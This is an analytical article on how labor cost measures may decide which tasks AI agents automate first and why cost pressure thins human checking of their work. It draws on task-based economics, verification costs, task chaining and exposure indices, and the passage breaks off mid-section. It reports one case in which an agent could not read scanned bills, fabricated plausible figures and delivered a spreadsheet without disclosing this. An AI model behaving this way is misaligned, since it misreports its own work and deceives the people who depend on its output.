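# Labor costs, AI agents and human oversight: which tasks are automated first and which are checked least

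## What labor cost share means and why it might steer automation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's records, without a person directing each step. One obvious reason employers adopt agents is to spend less on labor, which suggests that agents will first take over work in which pay makes up most of the cost. This forecast matters for safety as well as jobs, because human review of an agent's work is also a labor cost. If the forecast is right, it might also help predict where human checking will fall short.

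"Labor cost" can mean the share of a task's cost that goes to pay, the hourly cost of a worker's time, or the total an employer spends on people for that task. Different tasks often rank highest on each measure, so a forecast based on one can fail where a forecast based on another holds.

### Tasks, jobs and agents

Economists who study automation mostly reason about tasks rather than jobs. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine can take over only some of them. For example, airport kiosks now hand out boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do, while the same technology helps agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets quickly.

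In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) use the smartphone as an example of how production divides into tasks. Making and selling one involves design, the manufacture of chips and batteries, assembly, inventory management, quality control, advertising and transport. Each of these tasks, including quality control, has its own cost and can go to different workers or to machines. For example, craft workers, low-skill workers, robots, or people working alongside computerized equipment could do the assembly. They use "automation" to mean equipment, software or algorithms taking over tasks that people previously performed.

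The standard inventory of work tasks in the United States is the O*NET database, which the Department of Labor sponsors. Version 31.0 holds 18,838 task statements, and its classification covers 1,016 occupational titles. For example, the profile for insurance *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* lists 29 tasks, including examining claim forms to determine coverage, interviewing claimants, paying claims and attending trials. People in this occupation were paid to do oversight before AI systems arrived, since several of the tasks consist of checking: verifying the data behind a settlement, re-examining claims that other adjusters have investigated, and supervising adjusters to make sure they follow proper methods.

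The database rates tasks by importance, relevance and frequency, but it does not record what a task costs or how much of that cost is pay. The forecast is therefore harder to test, because it depends on labor's share of a task's cost and most researchers start with this database.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of a language model that can describe investment strategies and an agent that can execute the trades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that pursue goals, often specified by users in ordinary language, with access to tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and with much less human oversight or assistance. The amount of oversight depends on how the agent is set up. *How are AI agents used?* contrasts voice assistants like Siri, which seek the user's input for most steps, with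 programming agents like Claude Code, which can complete many steps from one instruction. In an insurance office, a chatbot might summarize a claim file for an adjuster, while an agent might read the file, request a missing medical bill, calculate the payment and send it.

### Labor cost share, hourly wage and wage bill

The labor cost share of a task is what the employer pays for human work on it, divided by everything the task costs:

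labor cost share = labor cost ÷ total cost

Labor cost here means wages plus whatever else the employer pays in order to have the worker, such as benefits and payroll taxes. Total cost adds materials, equipment, software, premises and services from outside. (Economists also use "labor share" for the part of national income that goes to workers. That is a fact about a whole economy, and it gives no guide to any single task.)

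The hourly wage is the price of an hour of work. The wage bill for a task is the labor cost of doing it once, multiplied by the number of times workers do it. The wage bill can cover one firm or the whole economy.

Two hypothetical tasks show how much these measures can differ. Task A is typing a paper form into a computer system, where almost all of the expense is a worker's time. Task B is a laboratory analysis that needs costly equipment and materials.

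| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost each time | $10 | $1,000 |
| Labor cost each time | $9 | $300 |
| Times a year | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| **Labor cost share** | 90% | 30% |
| **Wage bill per year** | $90,000 | $1.5 million |
| **Hourly wage** | $18 if it takes half an hour; $90 if it takes six minutes | $15 if it takes 20 hours; $75 if it takes four hours |

Task A has three times the labor cost share of task B, but task B's wage bill is almost 17 times as large. Either task could have the higher hourly wage, since $9 could pay for half an hour of a clerk's time or six minutes of a specialist's, and the other rows don't show which.

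Real occupations raise the same difficulty. O*NET lists the median pay of US claims adjusters in 2024 as $36.92 an hour, or $76,790 a year, and their number as 356,100. Multiplying annual pay by the number of adjusters gives a national wage bill of roughly $27 billion before benefits. This is an approximation because it uses median rather than mean pay. Neither the wage nor the wage bill shows what share of the cost of settling a claim goes to adjusters' time, and both describe the whole occupation rather than any one of its 29 tasks.

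### Three versions of the hypothesis

All three versions share a premise that Autor describes in terms of two forces, one technological and one economic. The technological force determines whether a machine can do a task at all, and the economic force assigns each task to whichever worker or machine does it at the lowest cost. The versions differ over which measure of labor cost best identifies the tasks that a machine can do for less than a worker.

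Under the share version, agents first take over tasks with a high labor cost share, because labor is the part of the cost an agent can remove. Even an agent that worked perfectly and cost nothing could only bring task B down from $1,000 to $700, because the equipment and materials would remain. The same agent would bring task A down from $10 to $1. A firm selling the output of task A could then undercut its competitors by a wide margin, and they would have to automate too or lose the business. However, labor cost share doesn't account for scale. A firm that performs task A only twice a year would save just $18 a year, too little to make automating it worthwhile.

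If wages steer automation, agents should first take over the work of highly paid people, since each hour saved is worth more. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used industrial robots extensively at its car factory in Japan but far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level. Nissan had much the same technology available in both countries, so the difference came from the price of labor. By the same logic, AI agents would automate the work of programmers and lawyers before that of data-entry clerks.

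The Nissan case is an imperfect guide to AI because Nissan's managers were pricing the same assembly tasks at two different wages, whereas lawyers and clerks do different tasks. The lawyers' tasks may be harder to automate for the same reasons that lawyers are expensive. The case also doesn't show whether the hourly wage, the labor cost share or the wage bill better predicts automation. With the same equipment and the same number of cars, higher pay raises all three, so each would have predicted more robots in Japan.

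In the wage-bill version, the incentive to automate a task depends on its total wage bill. Building an AI system, connecting it to a firm's records and testing it cost about the same whether the firm uses it a thousand times or a million. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses such economies of scale to explain why early adoption concentrates in large firms and standardized tasks. Suppose that an agent for either invented task would cost $200,000 a year. The firm could not recover that cost on task A, because the entire wage bill is $90,000. On task B, it would recover the cost by removing less than a seventh of the labor.

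Which wage bill matters depends on who builds the system. A firm that builds its own will look at its own payroll. A software company that sells one agent to thousands of customers can look at their combined payrolls, and a task that costs each office little may then be a large market. Cheap, ready-made agents would therefore weaken the link between a task's share of the wage bill and its automation within individual firms, but might strengthen that link across the economy.

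### What else might decide the order

Labor cost could also matter little. The most obvious alternative explanation is capability, since businesses may use agents wherever they work well. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, leans toward this explanation. It suggests that businesses favor uses where the model is strong and where automation creates enough value beyond the price of running it. Labor cost could still play a part, because some of that value may well be saved wages.

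A second candidate is how hard the work is to reorganize. Autor observes that automating a task takes more mastery than performing it, because someone has to codify the work well enough for a relatively inflexible machine to do it, whereas people can improvise when something unexpected happens. Agents are much more flexible than the machines of 2013, but an insurer that wants one to settle claims must still give it access to records, decide which cases it will handle, and determine who is responsible for a wrong payment. Adjusters also consult lawyers and refer doubtful files to investigators, so automating one task may mean redesigning several others. Even a firm with a very high labor cost share could find that reorganizing the work costs more than the labor.

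The cost of checking the output may matter too. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model automation in terms of two costs, the cost to automate a task and the cost to verify the result. They argue that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because a person could judge each result in seconds. If so, agents will tend to be adopted first where their work is easy to check. Their model also implies that as the cost of automating falls faster than the cost of verifying, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and competition pushes firms to deploy agents on them anyway. On this account, the cost of checking helps determine where agents are used early on, and later indicates how much of their work goes unchecked.

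These explanations overlap, so they will be hard to test separately. Reading and writing on a computer tends to require few materials, so pay is most of the cost. Language models can also do this kind of work, and software can deliver it without new machinery. Finding agents in tasks with a high labor cost share would therefore not be enough to show that the share caused their adoption. A convincing test needs tasks for which the explanations lead to different predictions, such as tasks with a high labor cost share that AI can do but that would be hard to reorganize.

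### Why oversight belongs in the same question

Oversight here means human work that reviews, corrects or stops what an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. According to the paper, an organization has to assign people to this role, train them, and give them time and resources, all within its economic requirements. In the paper's hospital example, an AI tool flags possible bleeding on a head scan. The hospital pays for a radiologist to interpret the image, a senior radiologist to audit the decisions, and a safety officer to watch for changes in the tool's performance over time.

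An employer that uses agents has to decide how many hours of human oversight to pay for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that no person can approve every action when an agent takes hundreds in a row. It recommends human decisions at checkpoints instead, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. But the employer who places the checkpoints also pays the people who staff them, so using fewer checkpoints reduces its payroll.

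*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) divides work into execution, which produces a first version of the output, and evaluation, which judges whether that version is correct and fit for use. Measures of AI exposure usually cover whether AI can perform a task, but not which of these functions the person supplies. The motive to save labor also applies directly to evaluation, because once an agent has taken over execution, the checker's pay is much of the remaining labor cost and becomes the next cost to cut.

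The share of work that gets checked can also fall without anyone deciding to cut anything. When execution becomes cheap, an organization can produce far more output with the same number of competent checkers. Gan works through the arithmetic. Suppose software can check a fifth of all output automatically, and the available people can cover half of the rest. Then 60 percent of the output is checked: 20 percent by software and 40 percent by people. If output doubles and the same staff work as hard as before, they can cover only a quarter of what the software leaves, and the checked share drops to 40 percent. Where software can check everything, extra volume doesn't lower the checked share, so the decline falls on work that needs human judgment.

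Weak oversight is not inevitable. An employer who bears the cost of mistakes has a reason to keep paying for checks, and for some tasks a reviewer saves the employer more than the reviewer is paid. But the savings from removing a reviewer are easier to see than the losses. The saved pay appears in the accounts within a month. If an agent wrongly refuses an insurance claim, the insurer may not find out until the policyholder sues a year later. It may never find out, in which case the policyholder bears the loss and the insurer's figures don't show it.

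## How a firm's cost comparison selects tasks

In the task-based model, each task goes to whichever of labor or capital does it more cheaply. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the model to the economist Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 described an economy as a continuum of product lines that either labor or capital could make. In his model, growth came from inventions that let capital take over lines from labor.

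Zeira's product lines were abstract, but in 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tied them to real work by asking which tasks computers could do cheaply. They argued that these were routine tasks, clerical or manual, because a programmer could write them out as step-by-step instructions. Skilled workers would keep problem-solving and complex communication, with computers as an aid, and less skilled workers would keep manual work that follows no routine. Language models can now do some tasks without such instructions, such as summarizing a medical file, so the cost comparison applies to many tasks that the 2003 model left to people.

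In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added new tasks to the model. Machines take over old tasks while people move into newly created ones, and labor can hold its share of income if the new tasks appear fast enough. Within any single task, these models treat people and machines as perfect substitutes, which keeps the rule simple. A firm automates a task when

cost of a unit done by capital < hourly wage × hours a person needs for a unit

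The wage in this rule can change as automation spreads. Workers who lose tasks to machines compete for other work, which lowers pay for that work and makes people cheaper relative to machines. Acemoglu and colleagues studied 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016 and found that a group's loss of 10 percent of its tasks to automation was associated with a 12 percent fall in its relative wage. A single insurer is too small to change what claims adjusters earn, so it can take the wage as given. A forecast for the whole economy that also takes wages as given may overstate how far automation will go.

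### What an agent saves, and when that covers its fixed cost

The basic rule leaves out two things that matter for agents. Labor is only part of what most tasks cost, and somebody may have to check the agent's work. Let L be the labor cost of doing a task once and M everything else, so that the labor cost share is L ÷ (L + M). Suppose the agent does the work for a fraction *a* of the old labor cost, and checking it costs a further fraction *v*. The task now costs *a*L + *v*L + M, which is L × (1 − *a* − *v*) less than before. Dividing that by the old total cost gives

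fall in unit cost = labor cost share × (1 − *a* − *v*)

The firm also pays a fixed cost F each year, however much it uses the agent. If the firm does the task N times a year, adoption pays when

N × L × (1 − *a* − *v*) > F

N × L is the wage bill, which determines whether the firm recovers its fixed cost. The labor cost share does not appear in this condition. It determines how far the price of the product could fall.

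The two formulas rank the hypothetical tasks from the previous section, typing a paper form (A) and running a laboratory analysis (B), in opposite order. The figures below assume that the agent and checking together cost 30 percent of the old labor cost and that the fixed cost is $200,000 a year.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Labor cost share | 90% | 30% |
| Unit cost before | $10 | $1,000 |
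| Unit cost after, leaving out the fixed cost | $3.70 | $790 |
| Fall in unit cost | 63% | 21% |
| Saving per year | $63,000 | $1.05 million |
| Saving minus fixed cost | −$137,000 | $850,000 |
| **Firm's choice** | Keep it manual | Automate it |

Under these numbers, a task is worth automating if its wage bill is above roughly $286,000, whatever its labor cost share. Task A would qualify if the firm typed about 32,000 forms a year instead of 10,000, or if four offices of the same size split the cost of one agent, since each office would then pay $50,000 to save $63,000.

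The hourly wage is not a separate term, but it affects *a*. If an agent costs $2 a form and the typist's time costs $9, *a* is 0.22. If wages double, *a* falls to 0.11. The checking fraction *v* would probably stay the same, because the checker's pay would rise too. Higher wages therefore reduce the cost of the agent relative to the typist's work, but not the relative cost of checking.

The condition also shows how much a firm saves by not checking the agent's work. If the 30 percent consists of 10 for running the agent and 20 for checking it, checking costs $300,000 a year on task B. That is more than the agent's fixed cost, though the firm would automate B either way. On a task with a wage bill of $250,000, the agent saves $175,000 with checking, which is less than its fixed cost, so the firm leaves the work to people. Without checking it saves $225,000, and the firm buys the agent. On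 these assumptions, every task with a wage bill between about $222,000 and $286,000 is worth automating only if nobody checks the result. The formula leaves out the cost of the errors that would get through, and it does not explain what determines *v*.

### From single tasks to a national forecast

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the same arithmetic to forecast how much AI will raise US productivity over ten years. The paper first circulated in 2024, and its numbers date from then. To go from tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that when one part of an economy gets cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the saving there multiplied by that part's share of output. He then needs only the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each.

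Acemoglu builds these from four inputs. AI could do or speed up 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by pay. Firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. On each of them AI saves 27 percent of labor cost. Labor makes up a little over half of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total cost is 14.4 percent. The forecast is the product:

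0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is a rise of 0.66 percent over a decade in total factor productivity, meaning output for a given quantity of labor and capital. Acemoglu lowers the figure to 0.53 percent because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and some of the later gains will have to come from harder ones.

The last two inputs form the same unit cost formula as before, with 0.27 in place of 1 − *a* − *v*. However, the labor share here is for whole industries, so the calculation can't test whether tasks with a high labor share are automated first.

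At least two of the inputs are out of date. The 27 percent figure is the average from two early experiments in which people did their jobs with a chatbot's help. In one, professionals wrote documents with ChatGPT, and in the other, customer-support staff worked with an AI assistant. An agent that completes the whole task saves much more when it succeeds. The 19.9 percent figure comes from 2023 ratings of what language models could do then, or could soon do with extra software, and models have improved a great deal since. Labor's share of costs changes slowly, so that input still looks usable.

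The 23 percent figure was always the most awkward input, because it is not about language models. Acemoglu took it from *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues that estimated what it would cost firms to build computer vision systems that could replace people at visual tasks. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only about 23 percent of the pay for visual tasks.

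### Choosing how much of a task to automate

Svanberg's team treated automation as a yes-or-no choice. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, from an overlapping group at MIT, uses the same list of 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations but lets a firm leave a task to people, have AI do some of it, or have AI do all of it.

The calculation starts with the cost of accuracy. The researchers trained an image-recognition model further under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty, which ranged from telling two categories apart to telling 500 apart. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated that a small system could replace 80 percent of the human work on a two-category task such as "damaged or not damaged." A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large would replace 91 percent. The first 80 percent is cheap, and each further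 percentage point costs more than the last. With 500 categories, the small system would replace 35 percent of the work and the larger one 75 percent.

To get from accuracy to labor saved, the researchers use entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty a decision has to remove. A person who sorts images unaided has to go from a blind guess to whatever accuracy the job requires. AI covers part of that distance and the person covers the rest:

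share of labor saved = uncertainty the AI removes ÷ uncertainty the task requires somebody to remove

The supporting evidence comes from psychologists' findings, from the 1950s onward, that people take longer to choose as the entropy of the choice rises. Much of this evidence concerns reaction times and quick choices, and it may not apply to skilled work. For example, a radiologist given a shortlist of three likely diagnoses may still read the whole scan.

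The firm then picks the level of accuracy at which the AI system plus the remaining labor costs least. If the system's fixed cost exceeds any possible saving in pay, the firm automates nothing. If further accuracy would at some point cost more than the labor it replaces, the firm stops at that point and people do the rest of the work. Otherwise it automates the task completely. To estimate the accuracy an AI system would have to match, the researchers surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes at each task. They also had GPT-4o estimate how many separate visual decisions each task contains, and five researchers reviewed the estimates. Inspecting a light truck, for example, comes to about 20 yes-or-no decisions.

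When each firm has to build its own system, about 11 percent of the pay for these visual tasks is worth automating, 8.4 percent through partial automation and 2.4 percent through full automation. More than 99.99 percent of firms automate nothing, because nearly all firms are small and, as with task A, their wage bill for any one visual task can't cover the fixed cost. The share of pay worth automating rises to 96.7 percent if all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share one system, and to 99.6 percent if the entire economy does. Even then, it amounts to less than 4 percent of all US pay, since most work isn't visual.

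Even when firms share the cost of a system across an industry, the difficulty of a task affects whether it is worth automating. Airport security screeners spend about 24 percent of their time on visual tasks with few categories, such as spotting signs of tampering on a bag. With industry-wide systems, nearly all of that time is worth automating. Zoologists spend 13 percent of their time on visual tasks that involve about 250 categories or more, and less than half of that time is worth automating.

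The paper concludes that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Its results support this for firms that build their own systems. But when one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percent. The paper calls that case an upper bound because it assumes that everyone who does a task does it similarly. Still, AI companies already sell general-purpose agents to customers in many industries, so for office work, it is probably less realistic to assume that each firm builds its own system.

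The model also has no separate term for a person who checks finished output, so *v* is zero in the notation used above. People do only what the AI leaves undone, so they have no part in a fully automated task. The shared-service figures would be lower if every firm had to pay a reviewer, because a vendor can spread the cost of building a system over thousands of customers, but each customer's outputs need their own review.

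Acemoglu's forecast is sensitive to the profitable fraction. Replacing his 23 percent with 10.8 percent lowers the ten-year gain from 0.66 to about 0.3 percent, while using 96.7 percent raises it to about 2.8 percent. If AI also saved 70 percent of labor cost, as it does in tasks A and B, the gain would be around 7 percent. These results are not forecasts, because the vision figures may not hold for language models and Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. But changing just two inputs varies the gain more than twentyfold, and both inputs depend on how firms buy and check AI.

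### What agents have cost in tests

Researchers have begun to measure *a* directly. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 computer tasks, including data analysis, writing and design, to 48 freelance professionals and four AI agents. The people charged $24.79 per task on average. An open-source agent framework cost $0.94 per task running on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models, which puts *a* between about 0.04 and 0.10.

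The agents' success rates were also 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than people's, and some of the failures were hard to see. One agent could not read the figures on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and delivered a tidy spreadsheet without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues note that people may still need to verify what agents produce, and the cost figures do not include that work. They also report that workers who used AI to automate a whole task took 17.7 percent longer than workers without AI, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Based on the study's percentages, this finding comes from roughly three cases, which is too few to generalize from.

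*Buildrix* (2026) found an even wider cost gap when it compared agents with engineers on eight building engineering tasks, such as modeling a heat pump and predicting a building's occupancy for the next day. An agent run cost $0.58 and took nine minutes on average, while engineers reported spending between 8 and 160 hours per task. If an engineer costs $50 an hour, the shortest task costs $400 in labor and *a* is about 0.0015. Quality was much closer than in the 2025 comparison: agents scored 78 on average against the engineers' 84, and matched or beat the engineer on three of the eight tasks. But only 79 percent of agent runs met every passing threshold, compared with all of the engineers' work.

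At these prices the running cost of an agent hardly affects the decision. What matters is how often it fails and what it costs to find out. Let *w* be the fraction of outputs that are good enough to use, and suppose that a person redoes the others at the full labor cost. The saving on each unit is then

L × (*w* − *a* − *v*)

With *w* at 0.79, *a* near zero and *v* at 0.2, the firm saves 59 percent of its labor cost. If checking took 0.6 of the original effort, the firm would save only 19 percent, even with an almost free agent. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If a fabricated spreadsheet passes review, nobody redoes it, so the failure looks like a saving.

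*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, uses a cost formula of this kind with measured review costs. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of AI work, at a cost of $86. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) re-analyzes the results and finds that review alone takes about 27 percent of the time an expert would need for the task, which limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times even if the model never fails. When experts also redo the failed work, the speedup is between 1.12 and 1.39 times, compared with the "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" that OpenAI's announcement advertised.

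These figures are enough to change the decision on task B. A speedup of 1.39 saves 28 percent of the expert's time, or about $420,000 of B's wage bill, which is well above the fixed cost. A speedup of 1.12 saves 11 percent, or about $160,000, and the firm would keep its laboratory staff. Models newer than GPT-5 should fail less often, which raises *w*, but this does not by itself shorten the review. *GDPval*'s estimate may be too high, because *v* should include only the extra review that an agent makes necessary. Supervisors also review people's work, as *GDPval* acknowledges, but its formula doesn't subtract that review.

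It is disputed whether agents will stay cheap as they take on longer work. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, observes that the well-known charts of how long a task AI can complete leave out cost, and argues that the hourly cost of the most capable agents may be rising too. But in public data from METR, which produced those charts, a successful run near the limit of each model's ability has typically cost a few percent of the human price, with no upward trend. Those data mostly concern software, and agents may tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them. Still, *a* would have to rise several times over to rival the cost of review in GDPval.

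### Chains of neighboring steps

So far, the firm could decide on each task separately. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They model work as a sequence of steps, where an agent can pass the output of one step to the next without a person in between. They call such a run of steps an AI chain. A person checks only the final output, so checking is a fixed cost for the whole chain, however many steps it has.

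In an insurance office, for example, collecting the bills for a claim by hand costs $5, and drafting the payment decision by hand costs $20. An agent does either step correctly nine times in ten. It costs almost nothing to run, but an adjuster must check every attempt, at $6 each, and the agent must start again after a failed one.

When the office considers each step separately, it has a person collect the bills for $5, because an agent would cost $6 ÷ 0.9, or $6.67. It has an agent draft the decision, also for $6.67, because a person would cost $20. The total is $11.67 per claim. If the agent does both steps in a row and the adjuster checks only the decision, the chance that both are right is 0.81, and the cost is $6 ÷ 0.81, or $7.41. The office therefore gives the agent both steps, even though an agent costs more than a person for bill collection alone.

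This weakens any forecast that ranks tasks by their own labor cost, whether as a share, a wage or a total. A firm can give a cheap step to an agent because it sits between two expensive ones. The chain also saves money partly by removing a point at which a person would have seen the work. In the insurance example, no one sees the collected bills unless the adjuster goes back to them. The $7.41 figure assumes that a check on the final decision will reveal a missing bill, and it is too low if the check doesn't.

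An agent saves less time when the steps it could do are scattered among steps a person does. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background reading, slides and examples in one block, which an agent could complete in a single chain. A tutor does similar work in between talking to the student, so an agent would have to hand back to the tutor repeatedly, and each handoff takes time.

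The researchers test the model by combining O*NET's task lists with ratings of AI exposure and records of how people use Claude, and they find three patterns that fit it. The steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other in an occupation's workflow. AI does fewer of the exposed steps when they are more scattered, even if the exposed share of the work is the same. When two occupations share a similar step, AI is more likely to do it in the one where it also does the neighboring steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because O*NET does not list tasks in order and the researchers had a GPT model supply the sequence. Neighboring steps may also resemble each other in ways the ratings miss.

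Chains also make automation less gradual. Small improvements in an agent may change nothing for a while, because the cheapest arrangement stays the same. Once the agent is reliable enough to make a longer chain the cheapest arrangement, the firm automates several steps at once.

### Jobs made of few tasks

The formulas above also assume that an employer can stop paying for the hours an agent frees. This is easier with a freelancer than with an employee who has other duties. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the example of a $10 million investment that would automate one task. If that task is the only one left in a job, the firm can eliminate the position and save the whole wage. If the job has 19 other tasks, the firm keeps the worker and saves little or none of the wage. Firms therefore have more reason to automate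 jobs that consist of few tasks. The article's main examples are long-haul trucking, which is mostly driving, and warehouse work such as picking and packing.

The number of tasks in a job should matter most where a firm has only a few people doing it. A firm with 100 people in the same 20-task job could automate one task, share out the rest, and employ 95, although it may have to wait for people to leave, and the remaining jobs get fuller. A firm with one person in the job cannot as easily cut a twentieth of a post. Firms with few people in a job are also the least likely to have a wage bill that covers the fixed cost.

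Firms may also prefer to keep the freed hours for other work. The article draws on *O-Ring Automation* by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, whose model multiplies together the quality of every task in a job, so that one badly done task spoils the result. When a machine takes over one of four equal tasks, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, the combined quality of those three is 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, or about 2.4 times what it was. Total output could then rise even if the machine did its task less than half as well as the worker had. That result depends heavily on the assumption about time, since few people do a task a third better because they have a third longer. But some benefit of this kind is plausible, and an employer who gets it would automate a task without cutting any pay, which would count as a failure under the saving formula.

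A reader commenting under the article infers that a firm may see little reason to automate a job with many tasks until outside suppliers have agents for nearly all of them. At that point, automating the last task would save a whole salary, so the job could go from safe to automated very quickly.

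## Exposure indices, wages and the actual use of AI agents

O*NET doesn't record what tasks cost, so economists can't directly test whether firms choose which tasks to automate based on cost. Instead, they use exposure indices, which estimate how much AI could do or speed up each occupation's tasks, and newer records of what people use AI for. Most of the indices ignore cost, so researchers have to add wages from other data to test whether agents are used more where they would save more money.

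### How the main indices are built

*The Future of Employment* (2017), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, contains the best-known index, which predates today's language models. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They judged 70 occupations by hand with help from machine-learning researchers, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to the rest, based on O*NET ratings of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation needs. They found that low-paid occupations were more at risk than well-paid ones. Their estimates cover what computers could do in principle, leave out wages and the price of the machines, and apply to whole occupations rather than tasks.

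In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Researchers usually turn these ratings into one of two scores. The β score is 1 if the model alone is enough and 0.5 if it needs extra software built around it, while the γ score is 1 in both cases. Acemoglu used these ratings in his productivity forecast. The ratings measure time rather than money, so halving an hour of a surgeon's paperwork counts the same as halving an hour of a receptionist's.

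In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Philip Moreira Tomei and Bouke Klein Teeselink built an index of how well tasks suit automation by reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model improves by trial and error against a score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the tasks. In *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), Lee, Cheon and Kim point out that gas plant operators and railroad conductors rank high on this index but not on indices based on language models. Reinforcement learning needs a quick way to score each attempt, so tasks that are easy to check may rank higher. The index does not account for the pay an employer would save.

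These three indices all measure what AI could do. In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, published a measure that also accounts for what people actually do with it. Their measure, observed exposure, starts from Eloundou's ratings and counts a task as covered only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use counts in full, and use in which a person works with the model counts half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If Claude fully automates tasks that take up half of a job's time and helps a person with tasks that take up another 30 percent, the job's observed exposure is 50 percent plus 15 percent, or 65 percent.

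Computer programmers rank highest, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and dishwashers, score zero. Across computing and mathematical occupations, Eloundou's ratings suggest that language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covers only 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory mention several possible reasons for such gaps, including legal limits, special software and steps where a person has to verify the work. For example, a language model could help authorize drug refills, but they had not observed Claude doing so.

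Workers in the most exposed quarter earn 47 percent more on average than workers with no observed exposure. This seems to be only weak support for the wage version of the hypothesis, because it largely compares office work with physical work, which a language model can't do at any wage. The most exposed occupations include well-paid programmers as well as lower-paid data entry keyers and customer service representatives. Data entry fits the share version better, since nearly all of its cost is labor. The measure also covers only Claude, so it misses work that people give to other companies' models.

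### Counting pay instead of tasks

A plain count of exposed tasks gives a yearly chore as much weight as something a worker does every hour. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate how much work and pay goes into each task. They start from O*NET's surveys, in which workers report how often they do a task, and convert the answers into times per year. "Daily" becomes 260, and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080. A task's share of a job is its yearly count divided by the total count for all the tasks in that job. They then calculate

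task wage bill = task's share of the job × total pay in the occupation

Combining this with Eloundou's ratings shows that tasks a language model could speed up with extra software make up 42 percent of employment but about 52 percent of the wage bill. Unexposed tasks make up 43 percent of employment but only about 34 percent of the wage bill. Tasks for which a chatbot is enough make up 15 percent of both. Agents are language models with software around them, so the category that needs extra software is the closest to what they do. On these figures, work in this category pays about one and a half times as much per full-time worker as unexposed work.

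The wage bill is also concentrated in a small share of tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi's data cover about 8,500 tasks, and the 85 with the largest wage bills account for 22.6 percent of all pay. The top tenth account for 66 percent. If the wage-bill version is right, much of the market for agents would lie in a small number of tasks.

These estimates assume that all tasks take the same time per occurrence. Suppose a claims adjuster answers messages every hour and attends court hearings four times a year. The method would assign 520 times as much work to the messages as to the hearings, even if each hearing took a whole day. Bouquet and Sheffi tested this assumption by recalculating the task shares with more time for non-routine tasks. The original shares explained 86 percent of the variation in the new ones when non-routine tasks took twice as long as routine ones, but only 56 percent when they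 took five times as long.

The method also divides pay evenly across the hours of a job, so an hour an adjuster spends filing is counted as costing the same as an hour spent negotiating. It can show that AI could speed up work in well-paid occupations, but not whether AI could speed up the tasks in those occupations that employers pay well for. It does not give labor cost shares.

### Published agent skills and wages

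The closest test of the wage version so far uses skill files, which people write to tell their agents how to do one kind of work. Each file has a short description of the skill's purpose, followed by detailed instructions. Many people publish theirs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Lee and colleagues argue that these files are better evidence of delegation than chat records, because somebody who writes a skill file has decided to hand over a task, while a single prompt may be a casual experiment.

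The researchers began with almost 3.8 million files collected in July 2026, about half of which they could retrieve. They removed files with no instructions or very short descriptions, files in other languages than English, files that a GPT model judged to be unrelated to work, and duplicates. That left 887,568 skills. They then used a language model to turn each skill description, and each of 17,951 O*NET task statements, into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can calculate how close a task is to a skill. From these similarities they built an Agentic Adoption Index:

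task score = average similarity between the task and all 887,568 skills

occupation score = average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance

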